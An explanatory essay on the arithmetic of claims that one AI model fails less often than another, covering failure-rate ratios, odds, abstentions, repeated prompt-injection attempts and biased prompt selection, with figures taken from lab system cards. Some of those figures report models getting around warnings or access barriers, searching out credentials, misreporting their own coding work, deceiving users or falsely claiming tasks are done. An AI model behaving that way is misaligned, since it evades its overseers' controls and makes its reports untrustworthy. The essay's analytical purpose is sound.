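# How to State a Relative Safety Improvement When Failure Rates Are Bounded

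## What labs claim and the ways to compare two failure rates

A relative safety improvement is a statement that one AI model fails less often than another, expressed as a proportion, such as half as many errors or a tenfold drop in deception. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, partly in a public announcement and partly in a system card, a longer technical document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Each figure compares the failure rates of an old model and a new one. A failure rate is the share of counted cases in which a model did the unwanted thing, such as stating something false or obeying an attacker's instruction. Because a failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, the same pair of rates gives very different numbers depending on whether one compares failures, successes or odds. Medicine has the same problem, since treatments also change rates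 that lie between 0% and 100%, and medical researchers have disputed which comparison to use since the 1950s.

### The claims of 2026

A typical case is OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT in May. On high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance, the new model made 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" (false statements presented as fact) than GPT-5.3 Instant. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. OpenAI didn't give the rates themselves, so the 52.5% reduction could mean that false claims fell from 40% of all claims to 19%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

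In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compared whole responses on financial, medical and legal prompts. Responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The May and August results cannot validly be multiplied to give a fall of some 85% in errors on high-stakes prompts over two releases, because the May figure is about claims and the August figure is about responses.

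The system card for the same update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports changes in factual error rates on three sets of difficult prompts. Sol's rates fell by roughly 60% on all three. Luna's fell by over 60% on the high-stakes set but only by about 30% on the other two, so the 62% in the announcement appears to come from the set where Luna improved most.

Earlier in that card, OpenAI reports other safety tests as success rates. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the model's messages that kept to policy was 0.967 for the previous production model and 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, but adds that it saw no matching rise in bad responses in live experiments. Few readers will notice at a glance that the failure rate tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The same tables make gains look smaller too, so there is no need to suspect a motive.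 But the card now reports a 60% fall in factual errors and a 200% rise in self-harm failures in forms that are hard to compare by eye.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses nearly every form of comparison. In a test of whether a model misreports its own coding work, the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol "exceeds that of Astra by 4x". In another test, of whether a model admits that its search tool is missing, the multiple is 10x. The text gives only the multiples. (Strictly, "exceeds by 4x" means five times as large, though OpenAI almost certainly means four.) To compare behavior in ordinary engineering work, OpenAI re-ran the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model and had an automated monitor flag misaligned actions and grade their severity from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, and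 Sol received 73. Neither received any at severity 4. OpenAI describes the difference as 53% fewer flags for Astra, and as "roughly half as many" in its *Safety overview* (2026), the short public version.

The Astra card gives other results as pairs of rates. Sol tried to get around a warning or an access barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The security company Gray Swan tested prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. Its estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. For OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, the card reports robustness instead of attack success, and robustness "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%". OpenAI's launch page lists 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra in a test of whether models stray beyond their permitted targets when a task is very hard or impossible. That last pair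 has no "times safer" figure, because calculating one would require dividing by zero.

Some multiples compare successes rather than failures. OpenAI wrote that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. If the earlier safeguards had blocked 5% of such activity and the new ones blocked 50%, the claim would be true, but the share that got through would have fallen only from 95% to 50%, a drop of just under half.

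Anthropic relies more on pairs of rates and on verbal descriptions. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. It also lists a 0.41% success rate for prompt-injection attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The choice of older model matters because Sonnet is a less capable line than Opus, and a weaker predecessor makes the improvement larger.

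A summary of an earlier Anthropic card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 90.3% and Claude Mythos Preview 95.4% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The gain is only 5.1 percentage points, but if every answer on the test is either honest or dishonest, the share of dishonest answers fell by 53%, from 9.7% to 4.6%. That is as large as the reduction OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 Instant.

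Other claims have no number and commit the company only to the direction of the change. Anthropic calls hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) "markedly improved" in its summary for Sonnet 5. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, it describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" in its safety overview.

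### Five measures and one convention

The old model's failure rate, *p*₀, is the baseline, and the new model's failure rate is *p*₁. When a case can end in only two ways, the success rate is 1 − *p*. (Some tests allow a third outcome, such as declining to answer, and then the two rates don't add up to 100%.) The odds of failure are failures divided by successes, *p*/(1 − *p*). A failure rate of 20% means one failure for every four successes, so the odds are 0.25. At a failure rate of 50%, the odds are 1, and they grow without limit as the rate nears 100%.

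These pieces give five ways to compare two models. The last column applies each one to Sol and Astra, which tried to get around a barrier in 64% and 19% of runs, respectively.

| Measure | Formula | From 64% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-rate ratio | *p*₁ / *p*₀ | 0.30 |
| Success-rate ratio | (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) | 2.25 |
| Absolute difference | *p*₀ − *p*₁ | 45 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] | 0.13 |
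| Log-odds difference | natural logarithm of the odds ratio | −2.03 |

All three ratios divide the new model's figure by the old model's, so an improvement gives a ratio below 1 for failures and for the odds of failure, and above 1 for successes. OpenAI's "4x" divides the old failure rate by the new one, which is equivalent to a failure-rate ratio of 0.25. For the absolute difference, we subtract the new failure rate from the old so that an improvement is positive. This difference can also be expressed as failures avoided per 1,000 cases, which is 450 here.

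"X% fewer errors" is the relative reduction, which is 1 minus the failure-rate ratio, or 70% here. It holds the same information as the ratio, so it needs no row of its own. Machine-learning papers may call the failure-rate ratio an error-rate ratio and the success-rate ratio an accuracy ratio. In medicine, when the outcome is bad, such as death, the failure-rate ratio is called the risk ratio or relative risk, and the success-rate ratio is called the survival ratio.

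The log-odds difference is the logarithm of the odds ratio. Unlike the odds ratio, it lets you add successive improvements. If one release changes a model's log-odds of failure by −1 and the next changes them by −1 again, the total change is −2. The log-odds scale, also called the logit scale, has no upper or lower limit.

The odds ratio equals the failure-rate ratio divided by the success-rate ratio (0.30 / 2.25 = 0.13). An improvement lowers the failure rate and raises the success rate, so the odds of failure always change by a larger factor than either rate does. In the example, failures fell by a factor of 3.4 and successes rose by a factor of 2.25, while the odds of failure fell by a factor of 7.6. A company that wanted the largest number would report the odds, and a reader who mistook that number for a ratio of failure rates would think failures had fallen by more than twice the actual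 factor.

The measures quickly diverge when applied to other published pairs. In this table, the failure rates for MASK and OpenAI's own prompt-injection test are 100% minus the published success rates.

| Test | Source | Failure rate, old to new | Relative reduction | Success-rate ratio | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a barrier | OpenAI | 64% to 19% | 70% | 2.25 | 45 points |
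| Prompt injection, Gray Swan | OpenAI | 27.0% to 8.5% | 69% | 1.25 | 18.5 points |
| Dishonesty on MASK | *Honesty & Hallucinations* | 9.7% to 4.6% | 53% | 1.06 | 5.1 points |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI | OpenAI | 3.77% to 0.21% | 94% | 1.04 | 3.56 points |
| Severity-3 flags in coding | OpenAI | 0.135% to 0.063% | 53% | 1.0007 | 0.07 points |

The first two rows have the same relative reduction but very different success-rate ratios. Astra respected barriers more than twice as often as Sol, but withstood Gray Swan's attacks only a quarter more often. The MASK result and the coding flags both have a relative reduction of 53%, although the new model avoids 51 failures per 1,000 cases in one and fewer than one in the other. OpenAI's own prompt-injection test shows the largest gain in the table by relative reduction, but one of the smallest by success-rate ratio. The ratio can't show a large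 gain when the old model already succeeded nearly every time.

### What "twice as safe" could mean

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 60% of a set of hostile prompts, and its maker announces that the next version is twice as safe. The maker could have honestly reached that claim in at least three ways.

When a maker calls its new model "twice as safe" as an old one that failed on 60% of hostile prompts, the claim can mean three things. The maker may have halved the failure rate, to 30%. It may have doubled the rate of safe answers from 40% to 80%, which leaves a failure rate of 20%. Or it may have halved the odds of failure from 1.5 to 0.75, which corresponds to a failure rate of 0.75/1.75, or 42.9%. Out of 1,000 hostile prompts, the new model would fail on 300, 200 or 429 respectively, so the lowest count is less than half the highest.

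With a starting failure rate of 10%, halving the failures gives 5%, and halving the odds of failure gives 5.3%, which is nearly the same. Doubling the successes is impossible, because the old model already succeeded 90% of the time and the new one would have to succeed 180% of the time. Successes can double only if the old model failed at least half the time, so on this reading a model that fails less often than that can never become "twice as safe". Most people who hear the phrase probably think of halving the failures, but the company could have meant something else by it.

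Prices, like lengths, can be compared without this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), or $16 in a faster mode. The faster mode costs twice as much, and "twice" has only one meaning here. A price cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, so it can always double. It also has no complement that shrinks as the price grows and that a seller could report instead.

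Some quantities without a ceiling can be stated in two ways that are easy to convert. Anthropic's faster mode produces text up to 2.5 times as fast, so each token takes as little as 0.4 times as long. These figures are reciprocals, so readers can convert one to the other without further information. Failure and success rates instead add up to 100%. Cutting a 60% failure rate by 30 points halves it, but raises the success rate by three quarters, from 40% to 70%. Converting between those two proportions requires the baseline, which announcements tend to omit.

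Odds behave like speed in this respect. The odds of success are 1 divided by the odds of failure, so an odds ratio gives the same factor whether one compares successes or failures. This is an advantage, but hardly anyone thinks in odds.

### What to ask of a claim

To interpret "half as many" or "68% fewer", readers need to know what the lab counted. Astra's halving applies to severity-3 flags. The share of tasks with milder flags, at severity 1 and 2, fell 30%, from 19.46% to 13.62%, and flags for searching out credentials became more frequent. Readers also need to know the measure, since "4x" alone could refer to failures, successes, odds or blocked requests.

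The baseline depends on the test conditions as much as on the older model. OpenAI tested Astra and the older model, Sol, on computer tasks in simulated workplaces, where a careless model might send data to the wrong person or make a purchase without permission. Without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused such outcomes 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%, a reduction of 82%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a reduction of 62.5%. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller reduction is closer to what they experience, though it also comes from tasks that OpenAI deliberately made adversarial.

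Finally, the 53% reduction in coding flags is uncertain because it is based on only 107 flags among more than 54,000 tasks and depends on an automated monitor's judgment. If the monitor missed ten of Astra's severe actions and none of Sol's, the true reduction would be 40%.

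## Deciding what counts as a failure, and out of how many

A failure rate is a fraction, so a lab must decide what to count as a failure and what to divide by before comparing two models. These decisions can change the result as much as the later choice between ratios, differences and odds. On the same test, one model can have 47% or 34% fewer errors than another, depending on whether the lab counts false statements or the answers that contain them.

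### False claims and flawed answers

OpenAI checks ChatGPT's accuracy by giving each new model prompts that resemble real conversations. Another AI model, with web access, then looks for factual errors in the answers. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both the share of claims with any factual error and the share of responses with at least one major error.

The card shows these rates only in charts. Lyubimova, in *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, puts the rate of false claims at 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the rate of responses with a major error at 8.8% and 5.8%. The rate of false claims therefore fell by 47%, but the rate of responses with a major error fell by only 34%. Because the published rates are rounded, the true reduction in false claims could be anywhere between 41% and 52%.

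OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), allows a partial check. It reports that responses with errors were 30% less common. Its appendix lists 91.2% of the old model's answers and 93.9% of the new one's as free of errors when both could search the web, so the failure rate fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, a 31% reduction. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of less than 6%. The announcement doesn't give error rates for individual claims, so the 47% depends on Lyubimova's reading of a chart.

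The relative improvement also depends on the baseline, because GPT-5.1 Thinking was less accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking. By Lyubimova's figures, GPT-5 Thinking had error rates of 1.1% for claims and 7.3% for responses. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates were only 27% and 21% lower than those.

The reduction in failures can be larger for responses than for claims, as it was in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the underlying rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, which covers a later release, gives only relative figures, from prompts where users had flagged factual errors.

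| New model and old model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking and o3 | 12.7% to 4.5% (65% fewer) | 22.0% to 4.8% (78% fewer) |
| GPT-5 Main and GPT-4o | 12.9% to 9.6% (26% fewer) | 20.6% to 11.6% (44% fewer) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% to 0.8% (47% fewer) | 8.8% to 5.8% (34% fewer) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | 33% fewer | 18% fewer (any error) |

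The share of responses with an error can fall proportionally less than the share of false claims, because fixing one error doesn't make a response correct if it contains others. Suppose a response contains ten claims, and each has the same independent chance of being false. If that chance falls from 15% to 10%, the share of responses with at least one error falls from 80% to 65%, which is a reduction of 19% instead of 33%. These reductions are close to the GPT-5.4 result, though OpenAI has not published the rates that would confirm this explanation. When errors are rare, few responses contain more than one, and the two reductions are nearly equal.

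The same arithmetic can't explain the GPT-5 rows, where the error rate fell more for responses than for claims. One likely reason is that the response rate covers only major errors, which may have fallen faster than minor ones. Another is that GPT-5 Main's responses were shorter, with an average of 5.9 correct claims compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o, so each had fewer chances to contain an error. Combining those averages with the error rates gives roughly 1.01 false claims per response for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5 Main, a 38% reduction, compared with 26% for the share of claims that were false.

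Each unit has a weakness. A model can lower its claim rate by padding its answers with obvious truths, and its response rate by writing less. The response rate is probably more useful to someone who will act on a whole answer, such as a patient asking about a drug. But a lab should publish both rates, along with the number of claims per response, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

### Questions the model declines

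A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain by saying it doesn't know. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5 Thinking Mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model's failure rate is much lower if we count only wrong answers as failures (26% against 75%), but slightly higher if we also count abstentions (78% against 76%).

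| Failure | Out of | o4-mini | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | All questions | 75% | 26% | 65% fewer |
| Wrong answer | Questions attempted | 75.8% | 54.2% | 28.5% fewer |
| Wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 98.7% | 33.3% | 66% fewer |
| Wrong answer or abstention | All questions | 76% | 78% | 3% more |

Dividing the number of false answers by all questions shows how often a user will receive one. Dividing by attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. The improvement is much smaller by this measure, and more than half of the new model's answers were still wrong. Dividing by the questions a model did not answer correctly shows how it behaves when it lacks the answer. That reduction is close to the 65% only because the two models knew about the same amount.

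OpenAI argues that errors are worse than abstentions and that tests should penalize them more. That seems right for most uses, but a model can easily achieve a low error rate by abstaining. The research paper behind the post, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI's SimpleQA results contain a milder case. GPT-5 Thinking Nano, the smallest model in the family, answered 31% of all questions wrong and 11% right, while the full GPT-5 Thinking answered 40% wrong and 55% right. Nano was safer as measured by errors out of all questions, but among the questions each model attempted, Nano was wrong 74% of the time and the full model 42%.

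Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

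The firm also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. If Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and has a net score of 46, it was wrong on about 22%, which is about 69% of the questions it did not get right. Carbon must have been right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1 therefore gets more questions right than Carbon, but guesses far more often on those it can't answer correctly. A reader who took its hallucination rate of about 69% for the share of all answers that are false would overstate that share by a factor of three.

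*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on an earlier round of scores, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142% of all questions under that definition. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its net score of 13.

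This denominator also shrinks as a model learns. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The next version learns the answers to 30 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and is otherwise the same. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%. A model that knows little can also score well by abstaining. In the September 2026 results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question it was unsure of. The hallucination rate is a good measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but a claim based on it should also report the model's accuracy.

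A test's prompt can also raise the failure rate by making it harder for a model to abstain. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and counted how often a model answered anyway. When the prompt left room to explain that the image was missing, the rate rose by a factor of 1.6, from 34.1% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 54% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, the rate rose by a factor of 2.6, from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI attributes the difference to the new model following instructions more strictly.

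### One attempt or many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark consists of 1,810 attacks. It reports the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, which is 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. To find the rate per attempt, we take the fifteenth root of the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. For Sol, the fifteenth root of 0.730 is 0.979, so an attempt would succeed about 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.59% for Astra. The formula then gives the rate for any number of attempts, provided that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

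| Attempts | Breaches, Sol | Breaches, Astra | Failure-rate ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio of log success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.59% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 87.7% | 44.7% | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 94.8% | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.28 |

Astra has 72% fewer breaches than Sol with one attempt, 49% fewer with 100, and only 5% fewer with 500, although neither model has changed. Measured by the odds ratio, the improvement instead looks larger as the number of attempts grows. A lab could report almost any figure it liked by choosing both the number of attempts and the measure.

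The last column stays constant. After *k* attempts, the logarithm of a model's success rate is *k* times the logarithm of 1 − *p*, so *k* cancels when we divide Astra's figure by Sol's. An attacker therefore needs 1/0.28, or about 3.5, times as many attempts against Astra for the same chance of a breach. An even chance would take 33 attempts against Sol and 117 against Astra.

This result depends on every attempt being equally likely to succeed, which surely isn't true of Gray Swan's benchmark. Its scenarios span coding, tool use and computer use, and the published rate is an average over them. At one extreme, every attack on a given model could work in some scenarios and none could work in the others. The rates would then be 27.0% and 8.5% after either one attempt or 1,000 per scenario, and the failure-rate ratio would stay at 0.31.

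When scenarios vary in difficulty, the ranking of two models can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose attackers can never breach an old model in half of the scenarios, but each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in the other half. Against the new model, each attempt succeeds 1% of the time in every scenario. On a single attempt, the average breach rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the maker could announce an 80% reduction. Over 100 attempts, the old model's rate levels off at 50%, while the new model's reaches 63%. Only a measurement at 100 attempts would reveal the reversal. OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results follows good practice by including the rates at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

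*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) also provides direct evidence that a model's errors are not independent. It tested models that locate objects in images by clicking on them. When a model clicked on the wrong point, a second call to the same model repeated the error in 64% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. Visual errors may differ from lapses under attack, but this result is a reason to treat any extrapolation from 15 attempts to 100 as a rough guide.

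OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, in which failures fell by 94%, counts single attacks instead. If those attacks were independent and alike, 100 of them would have a 98% chance of breaching Sol at least once and a 19% chance of breaching Astra, a reduction of 81%. But the difference in units explains little of the gap between this test and Gray Swan's, because converting Gray Swan's 69% reduction to single attempts raises it only to 72%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that Sol's 3.77% failure rate measures successful attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

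### Long tasks and consistent answers

A task with many steps follows the same algebra, since one mistake can ruin it just as one successful attack can breach a model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. If *p* is the failure rate per step, the chance of finishing *t* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *t* gives the longest task that the model can complete at that rate:

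*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a failure rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. On a 100-step task, the same improvement lowers the share of failed tasks from 63% to 39%, a relative reduction of 38%. On a 1,000-step task, both models fail more than 99% of the time and the relative reduction is under 1%, but the new model succeeds about 154 times as often. A company could truthfully advertise any of these numbers for the same change in the model.

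Sinha and colleagues then tested their own assumptions. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per step, it would have lasted 69 turns.

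To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse a model did at turn 100, which suggests that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Accuracy also declined somewhat when the record had no errors, so the length of the task played a part too. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. The formula may therefore underestimate failures for a model whose errors compound and overestimate them for one that corrects its errors, so a lab that wants to make a claim about long tasks should measure performance on them directly.

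Ordinary questions also become harder when a test demands consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

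So a failure rate of 2% to 4% became one of 7.6% to 19.5%. It would have been higher if the errors had been independent. Four tries at each of four prompts makes sixteen answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The actual scores suggest that a model's errors cluster on certain prompts, as the clicking errors did. The single-try rate matters to a user who asks a question once, and the consistent rate matters to a company that wants to automate a routine job and leave it unattended.

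### Prompts that an earlier model failed

Labs like difficult tests, because a test that every model passes can't show progress. The easiest way to build one is to collect prompts on which existing models failed. But such a test favors the new model even when it is no better.

Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts. Both fail on the same 60 prompts, and each fails alone on another 40. The models have the same failure rate, but a test that contains only some of the prompts may not show this.

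| Prompts in the test | Old model fails | New model fails | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 | None |
| The 100 that the old model failed | 100 | 60 | 40% fewer |
| The 100 that the new model failed | 60 | 100 | 67% more |
| The 140 that either model failed | 100 | 100 | None |

The second row shows the usual situation, because the lab collects the prompts before the new model exists. The 40 prompts that only the old model failed count as improvements, but the test leaves out the 40 that only the new model would fail.

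The bias shrinks if the lab runs the old model again, since models answer with some randomness and the old one may pass a few of its former failures. If it failed on 80 of the 100 the second time, the apparent reduction would be 25%. If it failed on only 60, there would be no bias at all. What matters is whether a model's past failures predict its own future failures better than they predict another model's. In *From Seeing to Reporting* they clearly did. A second call to GPT-6.1 repeated 83% of its wrong clicks, but a different model made the same wrong click in only 39% of those cases. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the shares were 64% and 29%, and for Gemini 3.8 they were 73% and 48%. (The other model might still have clicked on a different wrong point, so these are not failure rates.)

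Some failures also depend on the exact wording of a prompt. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several phrasings of each question. Of the GSM8K school mathematics questions it had originally failed, the median model could answer 64% under at least one other phrasing and 28% under most phrasings. If a lab keeps the original wording, it also keeps any bad luck the old model had with that wording. Rewording the prompts before testing both models would remove part of the new model's advantage, but not the part that comes from real differences in which prompts are hard for each model.

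OpenAI discloses how it selects its prompts. The Astra card says that its Production Benchmarks, which test for disallowed content, use "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses" and that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI also says that older models' lower scores on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help) are expected, because "the evaluation prompts were intentionally adversarial and designed to jailbreak earlier models". An attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training wrote half of those prompts. This is a sensible way to check whether Astra merely memorized known attacks, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, since the attackers' instructions were to defeat past GPT models.

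The warnings are mostly about absolute rates, so readers may recognize that the rates are too high but miss that the comparison can also be unsound, as in the example above. The problem is most acute for one of OpenAI's two measures on conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors. This measure counts how often a model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Every one of those errors came from an earlier model, so a new model that made just as many mistakes, but different ones, would look greatly improved.

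Removing easy prompts is less harmful, as long as the lab removes only those that both models pass. Suppose an old model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on 25, and the lab drops 900 prompts that neither failed. The failure rates rise from 5% and 2.5% to 50% and 25%, but their ratio stays at 0.5. The success-rate ratio rises from 1.03 to 1.5, and the odds ratio falls from 0.49 to 0.33. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.2 when it dropped jailbreak prompts on which all its models had been consistently safe. But if a lab filters the prompts before the new model is ready, that model may fail on some of the discarded ones without anyone finding out.

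Capability tests use the same kind of selection, sometimes more severely. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026) reports that the makers of that test of expert knowledge tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model could answer it. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 34.5% without tools, nearly 13 times as high, but much of that multiple comes from the selection rule, which pushed the early scores toward zero. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question for Humanity's First Exam only if at least one of five models from different companies got it wrong at least once in four tries. Using several companies' models spreads the disadvantage, but still favors models released after the selection. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a similar filter for difficulty, and Artificial Analysis has since removed questions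 that had become too easy. It warns that most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone.

A hard test doesn't always exaggerate the improvement, though. On prompts like those that had previously led ChatGPT to deceive users, OpenAI found that the deception rate fell from 11.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 5.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reduction of 54%. In samples of real traffic, it fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, a reduction of 79%. The new model may have improved most on the easier cases, which the hard set leaves out. Since the direction of the error is hard to predict, it is best to report results on a representative set beside those on the difficult one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* does this for disallowed content in its section on representative prompts.

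### Refusals

A model can also lower its failure rate by refusing more. On OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test, the score is the share of attacks for which the model refused to give unsafe help, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more conservative for users whom it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Testing Astra with that setting turned up would probably produce fewer failures, even though the model would be no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

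For this reason, a claim about unsafe answers needs a second failure rate, the share of legitimate requests that the model refused. OpenAI plots the two together in the Astra card and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The legitimate requests should resemble the dangerous ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, because almost any model will answer a plainly harmless request, such as one for a recipe.

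## How each measure behaves as failures become rare

The two failure rates a lab compares tend to fall toward zero with successive releases, and the five measures respond very differently as they do. The table below shows the value of each measure when the failure rate is halved from four starting points.

| Failure rate | Failure-rate ratio | Success-rate ratio | Absolute difference | Odds ratio | Log-odds difference |
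|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 25 points | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.50 | 1.125 | 10 points | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.50 | 1.010 | 1 point | 0.495 | −0.70 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.001 | 0.1 points | 0.4995 | −0.69 |

The failure-rate ratio stays at 0.50 only because the failure rate is halved in every row, so the table can't show that the ratio is the right measure. It does show how much the other measures depend on the starting failure rate.

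No model can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the success-rate ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the old success rate. This cap is 2 if the old model succeeded half the time, 1.25 if it succeeded 80% of the time, and about 1.02 if it succeeded 98% of the time. By this measure, a lab that eliminated every failure of a model that was already safe in 98% of cases could say only that the new model is safe about 2% more often.

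The absolute difference can't exceed the old failure rate. Suppose a lab starts at a 50% failure rate and halves it with every release. The first release lowers the rate by 25 percentage points and the eighth lowers it by 0.2. Each release removes half of the remaining failures, but someone who looked only at the percentage-point drops would think progress had nearly stopped.

The odds ratio moves toward the failure-rate ratio. To see why, we can write the odds ratio as a product:

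odds ratio = failure-rate ratio × (1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁)

The fraction on the right is the old success rate divided by the new one. When both models nearly always succeed, it is close to 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the failure-rate ratio. For an improvement, the fraction lies between 1 − *p*₀ and 1, so the odds ratio can fall below the failure-rate ratio by at most a proportion *p*₀. The gap is at most 2% when the old failure rate is 2%, but can be almost 50% when the old failure rate is 50%. As failures become rare, the log-odds difference likewise approaches the natural logarithm of the failure-rate ratio, which is −0.69 when the failure rate halves.

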